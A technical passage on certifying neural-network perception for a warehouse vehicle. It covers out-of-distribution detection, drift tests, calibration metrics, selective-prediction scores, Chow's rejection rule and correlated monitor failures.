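Every family of detectors needs a threshold for its score. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, notes that in simple detectors the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs often overlap significantly. Real outliers are also rare, which makes this worse. Suppose one picture in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. In a million pictures, it raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

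### Confidence far from the training data

A separate detector is needed because a network's confidence can rise as inputs become less familiar. For example, suppose a classifier with a single input x is trained on examples between −1 and 1, and its score in favour of "clear" is 2x. At x = 1, the probability of "clear" is 88 percent. At x = 10, the score is 20, and the probability of "person ahead" is only two in a billion. Many neural networks behave similarly far from their training data. They are linear within large regions of the input space, so in most directions their scores keep growing with distance, and softmax converts large differences between scores into near certainty. An ensemble of networks reduces this overconfidence only if its members extrapolate differently.

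According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), certification needs a way to identify inputs on which a network should not be confident. One suggestion it cites is to add a "dustbin" label for such inputs. Developers still have to train that label on examples, so it has the same limits as any other detector.

A domain check cannot replace the uncertainty estimate. A picture of a sleeve behind a rack is ordinary in a warehouse, so it passes the check even though it is ambiguous.

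### Why no detector catches every outlier

A detector has to accept some pictures that its developers never collected, because new pictures almost never repeat old ones exactly. Suppose two domains are identical except that a worker wears a rain cape in one of every 10,000 encounters in the first domain and never in the second. Developers who collect 2,000 encounters from the first domain have an 82 percent chance of finding no capes. Their data can then be the same as data from the second domain and lead to the same detector. That detector either accepts capes and misses an outlier in the second domain, or rejects them and raises false alarms on valid inputs in the first.

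More data would make capes less likely to go unseen, but the same argument would apply to something rarer. The developers have to add an assumption, for example that outliers have unusual features, and some outliers will violate it.

A manufacturer can still show that a detector works on named types of outliers, so TÜV AUSTRIA requires a list of abnormal scenarios, with separate data from each for setting the threshold and for testing. Suppose the manufacturer names five scenarios and claims that the detector flags at least 95 percent of the inputs in each. To be 95 percent confident in all five claims, it can allow a 1 percent chance of error for each. It then needs 90 independent occasions per scenario without a miss, because 0.95⁹⁰ is about 0.01. Pictures of the same cloud of smoke are not independent, so they count as one occasion.

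If the developers set the threshold on the same 450 occasions, they could make the detector stricter until no misses remained, and the test would prove nothing. Even if they set it on separate data, the test results do not extend to a sixth scenario. They can roughly estimate how the detector would perform on a new scenario by designing it without one of the five, testing it on that one, and repeating this for each of the others.

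### Novelty or error

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should reject exactly those inputs on which the network is wrong, rather than novel inputs, because its purpose is to stop wrong predictions. A novelty detector can cause a needless stop by rejecting an unusual picture that the network would classify correctly. Even a perfect novelty detector would miss errors on pictures that closely resemble the training data.

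One paper argues that novelty is ambiguous. In its experiment, brightening a set of test photographs in three steps reduced a network's accuracy from 94 percent to 80, 55 and then 38 percent. It is unclear at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution.

To test how well out-of-distribution detection can catch a network's errors, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector that accepted every picture from the original test set and rejected every picture from the out-of-distribution set. When the added pictures showed unknown kinds of objects, the detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most of the 18 experiments. It did worse when the added pictures were altered photographs, such as blurred or deliberately manipulated ones. They also compared six real monitors and found that the best at detecting novelty were not always the best at detecting errors.

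A novelty detector would probably miss a much larger share of the errors in a product than in these experiments, because unfamiliar inputs are rarer in a product. Suppose one warehouse picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and the network misclassifies all of those and 1 percent of the rest. In a million pictures, a perfect novelty detector catches 1,000 errors and misses 9,990.

Guérin and colleagues have the right criterion for scoring a monitor, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose monitoring thresholds, adopts it. They also found a simple way to improve monitors that accept only pictures whose features fall within the range of the training data. Leaving out training pictures that the network misclassifies narrows that range. On average, this raised the share of errors caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no increase in the proportion of false alarms.

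A certifier still has a reason to keep the domain check, because the performance test covers only the domain and provides no evidence for answers outside it, even correct ones. EASA examined this check in a joint project with the Swiss company Daedalean in 2020 and 2021, using a camera system that detects other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, write that ensuring inputs fit the distribution identified during development is "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on new data. They treat the check as part of the safety assessment of the whole system, together with uncertainty estimates and the software that tracks other aircraft. The document does not bind EASA in any future approval.

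If a guarantee depends on a monitor, the risk calculation should include the inputs the monitor misses. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is outside the domain and the vehicle's monitor misses 5 percent of these. The network then produces an answer with no guarantee in one encounter in 200,000. For a vehicle with a laser scanner, one confident miss in 500 is acceptable, so this adds little. For a vehicle without one, the limit is one dangerous failure in 5 million encounters, and these answers could cause 25 times that many.

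The two views are hardest to reconcile for new combinations of familiar features, a case that Valentin raises. The training data might include workers who kneel in bright aisles and workers who stand in dim bays, but nobody who kneels in a dim bay. If the network handles an image of such a worker well, it is unclear whether the vehicle should reject the image. Valentin proposes withholding some combinations from training and testing the network on them. A good result would give the manufacturer evidence for including similar combinations in the certified domain.

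### Gradual change

The mix of pictures can change even if every picture passes the domain check, for example because the operator moves more work to the dim loading bays. Shifts can also occur even when people try to prevent them. Schweighofer and colleagues cite research in which classifiers did worse on new ImageNet test photographs, although the researchers had followed the original collection procedure.

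Ideally, the manufacturer would track the error rate, but this requires people to label recent pictures. Two-sample tests, which need no labels, check whether two sets of data are too different to have plausibly come from the same distribution. These tests work poorly on raw pixels, so the developers first use a neural network to reduce each picture to a short list of features. They can then apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each feature. For every possible value, this test compares the share of each sample below that value, and its result is the largest difference between the two shares.

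Suppose the developers compare 1,000 encounters from certification with 1,000 from last month, using 32 features and one picture per encounter. With a Bonferroni correction at the 5 percent level, a gap between the two samples on any feature must exceed about 8.5 percentage points to trigger an alarm. If one feature is below a certain value in 30 percent of the certification encounters and 42 percent of the recent ones, the 12-point gap triggers it. The developers can instead compare all the features at once, using a measure of similarity between pictures. They then shuffle encounters between the two samples many times to see how often chance alone produces such a large difference.

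An alarm can occur even when the vehicle has not become more dangerous. With a million encounters in each sample, a gap of 0.3 points would be enough to trigger one. A change in the shares of aisles and bays does no harm if the network meets its requirement separately in each. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore combine the tests with accuracy measurements on freshly labelled data to determine whether the network needs retraining.

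### How far the error can rise

A mathematical bound links a change in the inputs to the error rate. Let h(x) be the true probability that picture x shows a person ahead, and f(x) the probability that the network gives. Let err(f) be the average difference between the two. If the distribution of pictures changes from p to q, then

|err_p(f) − err_q(f)| ≤ d(p, q).

Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of pictures. The bound holds because the error on one picture is at most 1, so the average error cannot rise by more than d, the amount of probability that has moved.

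For example, when a site goes from 10 to 50 percent bay encounters and nothing else changes, d is 0.4, so the bound allows the error rate to rise by up to 40 percentage points. In the earlier example with these shares, the rate of missed people rose by only 3.6 points, from 1.9 to 5.5 percent. The error rate rises by the full 40 points only if the network makes no errors on the pictures that became rarer and gets every one wrong among those that became more common.

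The bound is also hard to use because nobody can measure d reliably for camera pictures. Two samples of pictures normally have no picture in common, so a direct comparison gives the maximum distance of 1 even if nothing has changed. Comparing features avoids this but can underestimate d, because it misses any difference that the features leave out. The 12-point gap therefore suggests that d is at least about 0.12, whereas a safety argument needs an upper limit. For a requirement of one miss in 500, that limit would have to be below 0.002, and the test on 1,000 encounters detects only gaps above 8.5 points. The bound is a good reason to monitor the inputs, but it cannot replace measuring the error rate again.

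The bound also assumes that the relation between pictures and correct answers stays the same. Suppose grey tarpaulins on the floor appear in 2 percent of pictures and have always covered pallets, so the network correctly outputs "clear". Technicians then start working underneath them, and half the tarpaulins now hide a person. The pictures look the same as before, so d is zero and two-sample tests have no change to detect, but the error has risen by 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percentage point.

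If the true probability changes from h to h′, the limit on the change in error becomes

d(p, q) + E_q|h′(x) − h(x)|,

where the added term is the average change in the true probability over the new pictures. Unlabelled pictures provide no information about this term, however many the manufacturer collects. It needs correct answers for recent encounters, and it can require operators to report new working practices before they start. The laser scanner can provide some of the answers by recording encounters in which it detected an obstacle and the network output "clear", but it may also miss a technician who is lying flat under a tarpaulin.

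## Testing whether uncertainty estimates are reliable

Testers cannot tell from a single image whether an uncertainty estimate is right, because a 93 percent probability of "clear" is compatible with both a clear aisle and an occupied one. They have to judge many estimates together, based on what the estimates are used for. If the estimates feed a risk calculation, they have to match observed frequencies. If the vehicle uses them to decide which predictions to reject, wrong predictions have to get higher uncertainty than correct ones. Estimates that meet one of these requirements can still fail the other.

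### Calibration

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

If a network's confidence estimates are reliable, about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80 percent confidence should be right. Hardly any two pictures get exactly the same confidence, so testers group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of right answers against the average confidence. The points for a calibrated network follow the diagonal, and those for an overconfident network fall below it. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains, so an auditor should ask for the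 counts too.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram in one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. The table shows an invented test with 1,000 pictures.

| Confidence | Pictures | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–80% | 100 | 68% | 60% | 8 points | 0.8 points |
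| 80–95% | 200 | 90% | 84% | 6 points | 1.2 points |
| 95–100% | 700 | 99% | 98% | 1 point | 0.7 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 2.7 percentage points. Guo and colleagues suggest that developers of high-risk applications may also want to minimise the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 8 points here.

Both numbers depend on how the tester draws the bins. Even a perfectly calibrated network would show an average gap of about 2.4 points by chance in a bin of 100 pictures with a confidence of 90 percent. Opposite errors also cancel within a bin, so a network that is overconfident in loading bays and underconfident in aisles can have an ECE near zero.

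### Recalibration with a single number

Guo and colleagues found that newer neural networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9 percent, while a more accurate 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5 percent. Their plausible explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by raising the network's confidence.

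Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the network's scores by a number T before the softmax function converts them to probabilities. The developers choose the T that gives the correct answers in the calibration data the highest probability overall. With T = 2, scores of 2.6 for "clear" and 0 for "person ahead" become 1.3 and 0, and the probability of "clear" falls from 93 to 79 percent. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls this arguably the most common calibration method and notes that the best T is typically above 1 because networks are often overconfident.

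Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5 to 1.3 percent, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5 to 1.9 percent. It does not change which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. More flexible corrections can make calibration worse, as when one that fitted a full matrix of weights to the calibration data raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5 percent because it had far more parameters than 5,000 pictures could determine.

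Temperature scaling adjusts every confidence with the same single number, so it cannot correct overconfidence in the bays and underconfidence in the aisles at the same time. With only two labels, it also leaves the order of the pictures from most to least confident unchanged, so if the vehicle rejects the least confident 5 percent of its pictures, it rejects the same ones before and after scaling.

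### Scoring rules

A scoring rule penalizes each prediction based on the stated probabilities and the correct answer. The rule is proper if stating the true probabilities gives the lowest expected penalty. ECE is not proper, as Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* The negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are two common proper rules. The negative log-likelihood is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct label. The Brier score is the squared difference between each label's probability and the truth (1 for the correct label, 0 for the others), averaged over the labels.

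These rules penalise rare, dangerous errors very differently. If a person is ahead and the network assigns that a 1 percent probability, the log penalty is 4.6 and the Brier score is 0.98. At 0.01 percent, the log penalty doubles to 9.2, but the Brier score only rises to 0.9998. Ovadia and colleagues list both behaviours as drawbacks. A vehicle that brakes when the probability of a person reaches 2 percent would not brake in either case, so the two predictions are equally bad for it, but neither rule accounts for that threshold.

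### Intervals for distances

When the network estimates a distance, testers measure how wide its intervals are and how often they contain the true distance. In 1,000 independent encounters, intervals with a stated coverage of 90 percent should contain the true distance about 900 times, though chance alone could account for any count from roughly 881 to 919. High coverage is not enough, because an interval as wide as 0 to 50 metres would nearly always contain the true distance. Among methods that reach the required coverage, the one with the narrowest intervals is the most informative.

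For 90 percent intervals, the interval score, a proper scoring rule, adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance by which it misses the truth. If the interval runs from 3.2 to 4.8 metres and the person stands at 2.9 metres, the score is 1.6 + 20 × 0.3 = 7.6 metres. The score penalises misses on both sides equally, but only a person closer than the near end of the interval is in danger. All 100 permitted misses could be on that side, so the testers should count near-side misses separately.

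### Calibrated and useless

A calibrated estimate can be useless for deciding which answers to reject, as in the earlier example where the estimated chance of error is 3 percent in both bright light and near darkness. If 3 percent of the answers are wrong, this constant 97 percent confidence has an ECE of zero. Ovadia and colleagues note that this trivial solution is possible because ECE is not a proper scoring rule.

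The Brier score does detect the difference, because it splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

The Brier score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Uncertainty depends only on how common each outcome is, resolution measures how much the observed frequencies vary between groups of predictions with different stated probabilities, and reliability measures miscalibration. If a method gives every answer a 97 percent probability of being right, and 97 percent of its answers are right, its uncertainty is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291 and the other two parts are zero. A second calibrated method assigns an error probability of 1 percent to half the pictures and 5 percent to the other half. Its resolution is 0.02² = 0.0004, so its score is 0.0287. Rejecting the worse half would remove five sixths of the errors, but the second method's Brier score is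 only a little more than 1 percent better than the first's, a difference an auditor could easily overlook.

Conversely, halving every confidence ruins the calibration but doesn't change the order of the pictures. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue from such cases that rejection needs only a good order, since developers can choose the cut-off on labelled data without interpreting the values. That is right for the braking decision, but the probabilities must also be calibrated if the manufacturer's fault tree uses them or the vehicle combines them with those of another sensor.

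### A curve for ten predictions

Misclassification detection uses a classifier's uncertainty estimates to separate its wrong answers from its right ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

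Selective prediction rejects the most uncertain predictions. Its two basic measures are the acceptance rate and the risk, which here means the error rate among the accepted predictions. The table compares two methods on the same ten predictions, two of which are wrong. Ranked from most to least confident, the wrong predictions are third and tenth under method A, and fifth and seventh under method B.

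| Accepted | Wrong, method A | Risk, method A | Wrong, method B | Risk, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | 1 | 13% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | 1 | 11% | 2 | 22% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 2 | 20% |

Of the 16 pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, method A orders 10 correctly and method B orders 9, so their AUROCs are 0.63 and 0.56. But method B is better for a product that needs to accept only four predictions, because all four are right, while method A is better for one that has to accept nine.

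### What the common metrics reward

Jaeger and colleagues object that the AUROC ignores how many errors the classifier makes. Many uncertainty methods change how the classifier is trained, and therefore the errors it makes. Suppose a network makes 100 errors, and its uncertainty estimates separate them from correct answers no better than chance. A new training method adds another 100 errors, all with higher uncertainty than any correct answer. The AUROC rises from 0.5 to 0.75, although the network is now wrong twice as often.

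This has misled researchers. ConfidNet, a method that trains an extra network to predict confidence, had achieved a higher AUROC than dropout sampling on two photograph collections. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that result but also found that dropout made the classifier itself more accurate. They therefore propose averaging the risk over all acceptance rates, which gives the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. Dropout sampling had the lower AURC on both collections.

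Jaeger and two of his co-authors later criticised that proposal in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which shows that the AURC gives excessive weight to a few very confident errors. In the table, the average of the risk column is 0.153 for method A and 0.132 for method B, so the AURC ranks method B higher even though its order is worse. The main reason is method A's error in third place, which makes up a third of the accepted predictions when there are only three. In a test of 10,000 predictions, the most confident error has about 14 times the weight of an error in the middle of the order.

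Traub and colleagues divide the number of errors among accepted predictions by the number of all predictions, including rejected ones. They call the result the generalised risk and its average over acceptance rates the AUGRC. For the ten predictions, the AUGRC is 0.09 for method A and 0.10 for method B, so it favours A, as the AUROC does. Under the AUGRC, the most confident of 10,000 predictions has only twice the weight of one in the middle. They compared 13 methods on six image datasets, and replacing the AURC with the AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets.

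The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) gives very confident errors extra weight because it includes thresholds at which the vehicle would accept almost nothing. At the threshold the vehicle uses, an error that only just passes is as dangerous as a very confident one. This weakens the safety argument for the extra weight, which is that no workable threshold catches a very confident error. Traub and colleagues also found that the most confident errors in one dataset were often ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so the AURC can partly measure mistakes in the test labels.

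Both areas are meant for comparing methods in research, and Traub and colleagues recommend separate measures for a product with a fixed threshold. At the warehouse vehicle's threshold, the generalised risk is P(wrong and accepted), the first term of the bound on unsafe outcomes. The certifier needs this risk and the acceptance rate at that threshold.

### Comparisons under shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on data that differed from the training data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blur, at five strengths each. The table gives the ECE in percentage points across these 80 versions of two photograph collections. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

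| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout, 128 passes | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Every method's calibration got worse as distortion increased. Temperature scaling, which had worked well on ordinary test pictures, lost much of its benefit. On advertising data with randomly replaced entries, it did worse than no correction (a median error of 11.3 points compared with 9.7). Ensembles were the most robust overall. Doubling the width of a single network did not help, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone.

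In a test that mixed known and unknown bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65 percent of the time when its confidence was at least 90 percent.

These results are from 2019, the networks are small by current standards, and the distortions were artificial.

Jaeger and colleagues widened the range of changes in the data to include animals photographed at new sites, tissue slides from other hospitals and new breeds within known classes. They tested methods from four research fields that had rarely been compared with each other. None consistently beat the simplest, which uses the highest softmax probability. On wildlife photographs, for example, ConfidNet had an AURC of 0.143 and the plain network 0.062 (lower is better). A detector based on Mahalanobis distance did well on pictures of completely unfamiliar things, but on distorted CIFAR-100 pictures it was worse than softmax, at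 0.083 compared with 0.069. Traub and colleagues rescored most of these experiments with the AUGRC and again found that no method beat the softmax baseline everywhere, so the finding does not depend on the disputed AURC.

The same study found that low numerical precision can make uncertainty estimates less reliable. Computers round probabilities, so scores of 20 and 30 in favour of "clear" can both become a probability of exactly 1, and the order between them is lost. For one large network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.95 when the researchers calculated with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with 32 bits and 0.69 after storing the scores with 16 bits. Vehicle computers often use low precision to save time, so a test on a desktop machine can make the uncertainty estimates look better than they are in the product.

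### Does a threshold survive rain?

These comparisons show that estimates get worse when conditions change, but a certifier also needs to know whether a particular limit still holds. Patel and Jung (2026) examined this for lidar in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. The car standard ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to evaluate how a vehicle responds to triggering conditions, which are specific circumstances that can set off hazardous behaviour. Rain and long distances could be examples.

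Patel and Jung trained ensembles of four networks to detect cars in two public collections of driving data, KITTI and nuScenes. Their performance target limits the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over frames. They used the Learn then Test method to choose an uncertainty threshold in one condition, which guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the share stays within the limit there. Then they applied the same threshold in another condition and calculated a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections. The target is met in the new condition if the whole interval lies below the limit, and missed if the whole interval lies above it. Otherwise the result is undecided.

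When every frame was treated as independent, 168 of 240 results were decided. At a limit of 10 percent, thresholds set at near distances failed at far distances, and thresholds set in clear weather failed in rain, for at least one of two uncertainty measures. In one rain test, the share of wrong detections rose from 9 to 17 percent, although the AUROC also rose, from 0.844 to 0.856. The uncertainty separated right detections from wrong ones as well as before, but there were more wrong detections to begin with, and they were spread differently over the frames. A threshold moved from nuScenes to KITTI failed even at a limit of 1 percent, while the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.91. Uncertainty values were lower overall on KITTI, so the old threshold let through 25 percent of the wrong detections instead of 8 percent.

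Thresholds that did meet the 1 percent limit after a transfer accepted at most 29 percent of the correct detections, so most of the cars that the detector correctly found would not reach the planning software. Patel and Jung conclude that a safety argument also needs a target for missed objects.

However, frames from one drive are not independent. When Patel and Jung counted each recorded sequence as a single unit, only 5 of the 240 results were conclusive, all of them passes at the 10 percent limit. A 1 percent limit requires at least 299 independent sequences to choose a threshold and 368 more to test it, even if none contains an accepted error. The nuScenes validation data have 150, of which 24 are rainy daytime scenes. The study therefore does not prove that these thresholds fail in rain. It also covers only one detector design, and its rainy scenes differ from the dry ones in location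 and traffic. It does show that a good AUROC in rain is not evidence that the limit holds there, and that two widely used datasets are far too small to show whether it does.

### A test plan for an audit

A manufacturer can test uncertainty estimates the way Schweighofer and colleagues require accuracy to be tested, with a defined domain, independent samples and a pass mark derived from risk. The table sketches a plan for the warehouse vehicle. It assumes the developers have already set the temperature and the braking threshold using calibration data and will not change them during the test.

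| What to test | Data | Pass mark, fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| People missed with low uncertainty | 2,046 encounters each with standing, crouching and kneeling workers at reserved sites | No misses |
| Misses that the estimate flags | All encounters in which the network misses a partly hidden person | More than 90%, with 95% confidence |
| Probabilities just below the braking threshold | Independent pictures with a stated 1–2% chance of a person | Observed frequency not significantly above the stated one |
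| Needless stops | Whole shifts at reserved sites | Upper confidence bound below the rate in the safety file |
| Changed conditions | New sites, lamps and seasons, with the same threshold | The same marks as above |

The third test replaces the expected calibration error (ECE). In a hypothetical sample of 20,000 pictures, 1,000 have a stated chance of showing a person between 1 and 2 percent, averaging 1.5 percent. About 15 of them should show a person, but 28 do. The vehicle does not brake for any of these pictures, so its risk in this band is nearly twice the stated figure. The error adds only 0.065 percentage points to the ECE, which would still look excellent.

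The second test is hard because a good network makes few errors to test on. At the earlier rate of one miss per 50 partly hidden people, 2,000 such encounters yield about 40 misses. To show with 95 percent confidence that the estimate flags more than 90 percent of misses, it has to flag all 40, because if it flags only 39, the p-value is 0.08. The smallest sample that can pass is 29 misses, all flagged, which takes about 1,450 encounters. A report that an estimate "caught 9 of 10 errors" is therefore almost no evidence that it flags more than 90 percent. The manufacturer can collect errors faster by seeking out difficult encounters, but then the result applies to those encounters and not to the ordinary mix.

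When a measure's confidence interval has no simple formula, as with needless stops per hour, the testers can use the bootstrap. They draw encounters or shifts at random from the test data, with replacement, to make a new sample of the original size, then recalculate the measure. After they do this 1,000 times, the range containing the middle 95 percent of the results is the 95 percent confidence interval. Drawing single pictures instead would make the interval far too narrow, for the same reason that counting frames gave misleading results in the lidar analysis. If errors cluster at particular sites, the testers have to draw whole sites.

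An auditor should run the tests on the vehicle's own computer, at the precision it uses in service, and have people recheck the label of every confident error. If the test allows no misses, one wrongly labelled picture can make an adequate network fail. The recheck has to follow written rules and include a sample of the apparently correct answers, or the manufacturer will find only the label mistakes that count in its favour.

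The date of the plan matters as much as its content. Patel and Jung recorded their limits, conditions and predictions in version control before they calculated any outcome, and they state that they added the analysis by sequence later. A certifier can ask the manufacturer for a similar record. The plan should also specify what happens when a result is inconclusive, for example because the vehicle has encountered too few kneeling workers in dim bays. The manufacturer then has to collect more data on them or leave dim bays out of the certified domain.

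## Setting the threshold for rejecting a prediction

The test plan for the warehouse vehicle assumed that its developers had already chosen a braking threshold. Choosing any threshold means trading dangerous errors against needless stops.

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) defines rejection using a confidence score s(x) and a threshold τ. The product acts on its prediction for input x if s(x) ≥ τ and rejects the prediction otherwise. The definition does not specify a value for τ.

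### Chow's rule

A rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 derives the threshold from costs: reject a prediction when the expected cost of acting on it exceeds the cost of the fallback. If a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer 0 and a rejection c, the expected cost of acting is the probability of error. The product should therefore reject when

highest label probability < 1 − c.

With c = 0.2, the component acts only if one label has a probability of at least 80 percent. With two labels and c above 0.5, it never rejects a prediction, because the more likely label always has a probability of at least 50 percent.

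The warehouse vehicle's two kinds of error have very different costs. Suppose a false "clear" costs L, a needless stop costs S, and stopping for a real person costs nothing. If the probability of a person is p, driving on has an expected cost of pL and stopping (1 − p)S, so the vehicle should brake when

p > S/(S + L).

If a false "clear" is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the system should reject a "clear" prediction when its probability of being wrong exceeds about 0.1 percent. A manufacturer who sets this threshold at 2 percent is treating a false "clear" as only 49 times as bad. That ratio might be defensible for a single picture, but hardly for a whole encounter. An auditor can ask the manufacturer to state the ratio in writing.

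The cost of stopping can also depend on the situation, for example on whether the vehicle is carrying a tall load. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which c varies with the input.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, calls it inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data, as every neural network's are. But *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with c = 0.2, the rule accepts a prediction whether the label's probability is 88 or 96 percent. The vehicle's probabilities therefore mainly have to be accurate near the threshold, which is why the test plan examined the band just below it.

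In a certified product, the tolerated rate of harm limits how often dangerous errors may occur. Chow's rule, which weighs the consequences of errors against those of rejections, can only help to choose among the thresholds that meet this limit.

### What one monitor leaves

Suppose a product makes 100,000 predictions, 1,000 of which would be dangerous errors. A monitor rejects 5 percent of the predictions and catches 80 percent of the errors. It rejects 800 errors and 4,200 correct predictions, so about five in six rejections are needless. The product accepts the other 95,000 predictions, and 200 of them (about 0.21 percent) are wrong.

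Tightening the threshold further usually catches fewer errors per rejection, because the monitor has already rejected the predictions it ranks as most doubtful. If only 50 of the next 5,000 rejected predictions are errors, the product stops needlessly 99 times for each error caught, compared with about five times before.

The manufacturer might add a second monitor instead. If it catches 80 percent of the remaining errors, 40 are left. If it misses the same cases as the first monitor, all 200 are left, and the product may still stop more often. When each monitor misses a share q of the errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

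q² + ρq(1 − q).

With q = 0.2, a correlation of 0 leaves 40 errors, a correlation of 0.5 leaves 120, and a correlation of 1 leaves 200.

### How often they fail together

Some safety arguments assume zero correlation between failures. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), for example, uses p² as the chance that two independent sensing systems, each with failure probability p, fail at the same time.

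*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured the correlation between the errors of paired small networks that classify handwritten letters or small photographs. It was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks had the same training data, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they had separate data. Varying the architecture and starting weights made almost no difference. On the images with the most confident predictions, the correlation was close to 1, although errors there are presumably so rare that a few cases determine the figure.

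These correlations would invalidate a calculation that assumes independence. If two networks each miss one person in 500 and their misses are independent, both miss one in 250,000. With a correlation of 0.57, both miss about one in 875. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint misses six times as frequent as they would be under independence. Proving that the correlation is low enough also takes a lot of data. By the formula that Gottschalk and colleagues use, a manufacturer would need almost a million encounters to show that it is below 1/500, more than it would need to test the pair directly.

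A monitor that relies on the network's own outputs or features can fail along with the network. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested such a monitor on a network that finds runways in simulated landing pictures. The monitor caught 20 percent of the network's errors on the ordinary test pictures. Under the heaviest artificial noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of the pictures, and the monitor caught only 6 percent of those errors. A simpler monitor that checked brightness and similar properties of the picture rejected all of these noisy pictures.

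Language models show a similar weakness when they monitor themselves. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) asked four small models to state their confidence at each step of a solution. At the first wrong step, average confidence was between 95 and almost 100 percent, and in more than 91 percent of cases confidence had not noticeably dropped.

Shin and Kim explain why a second detector can perform well alone but add little to an existing one. Comparing a picture's features with those of its predicted class, instead of with the whole training set, raised a detector's AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the detector with the softmax confidence, the gain shrank to about 0.2 points because the confidence already contained most of the same information.

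Channels that share a component can all fail at once. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checks on a satellite catalogue that imported the same table of constants, so comparing them could never reveal a wrong entry in the table. For vehicles with camera, lidar and radar, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies delayed data and wrong calibration as faults that redundancy may not cover.

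A second channel can still be useful. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Yet letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. A manufacturer can claim this kind of benefit if it has run both channels on the same errors and counted those that both missed, but it should not multiply two separate miss rates.

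### From pictures to hazards per hour

These percentages are for single predictions, but an accident usually takes several wrong ones. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) analysed a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 kilometres an hour. Its lidar detector produces ten outputs a second. The tracking software drops the stopped car only after nine misses in a row, and in the worst case, a crash becomes unavoidable after five more, so a crash requires at least 14 misses.

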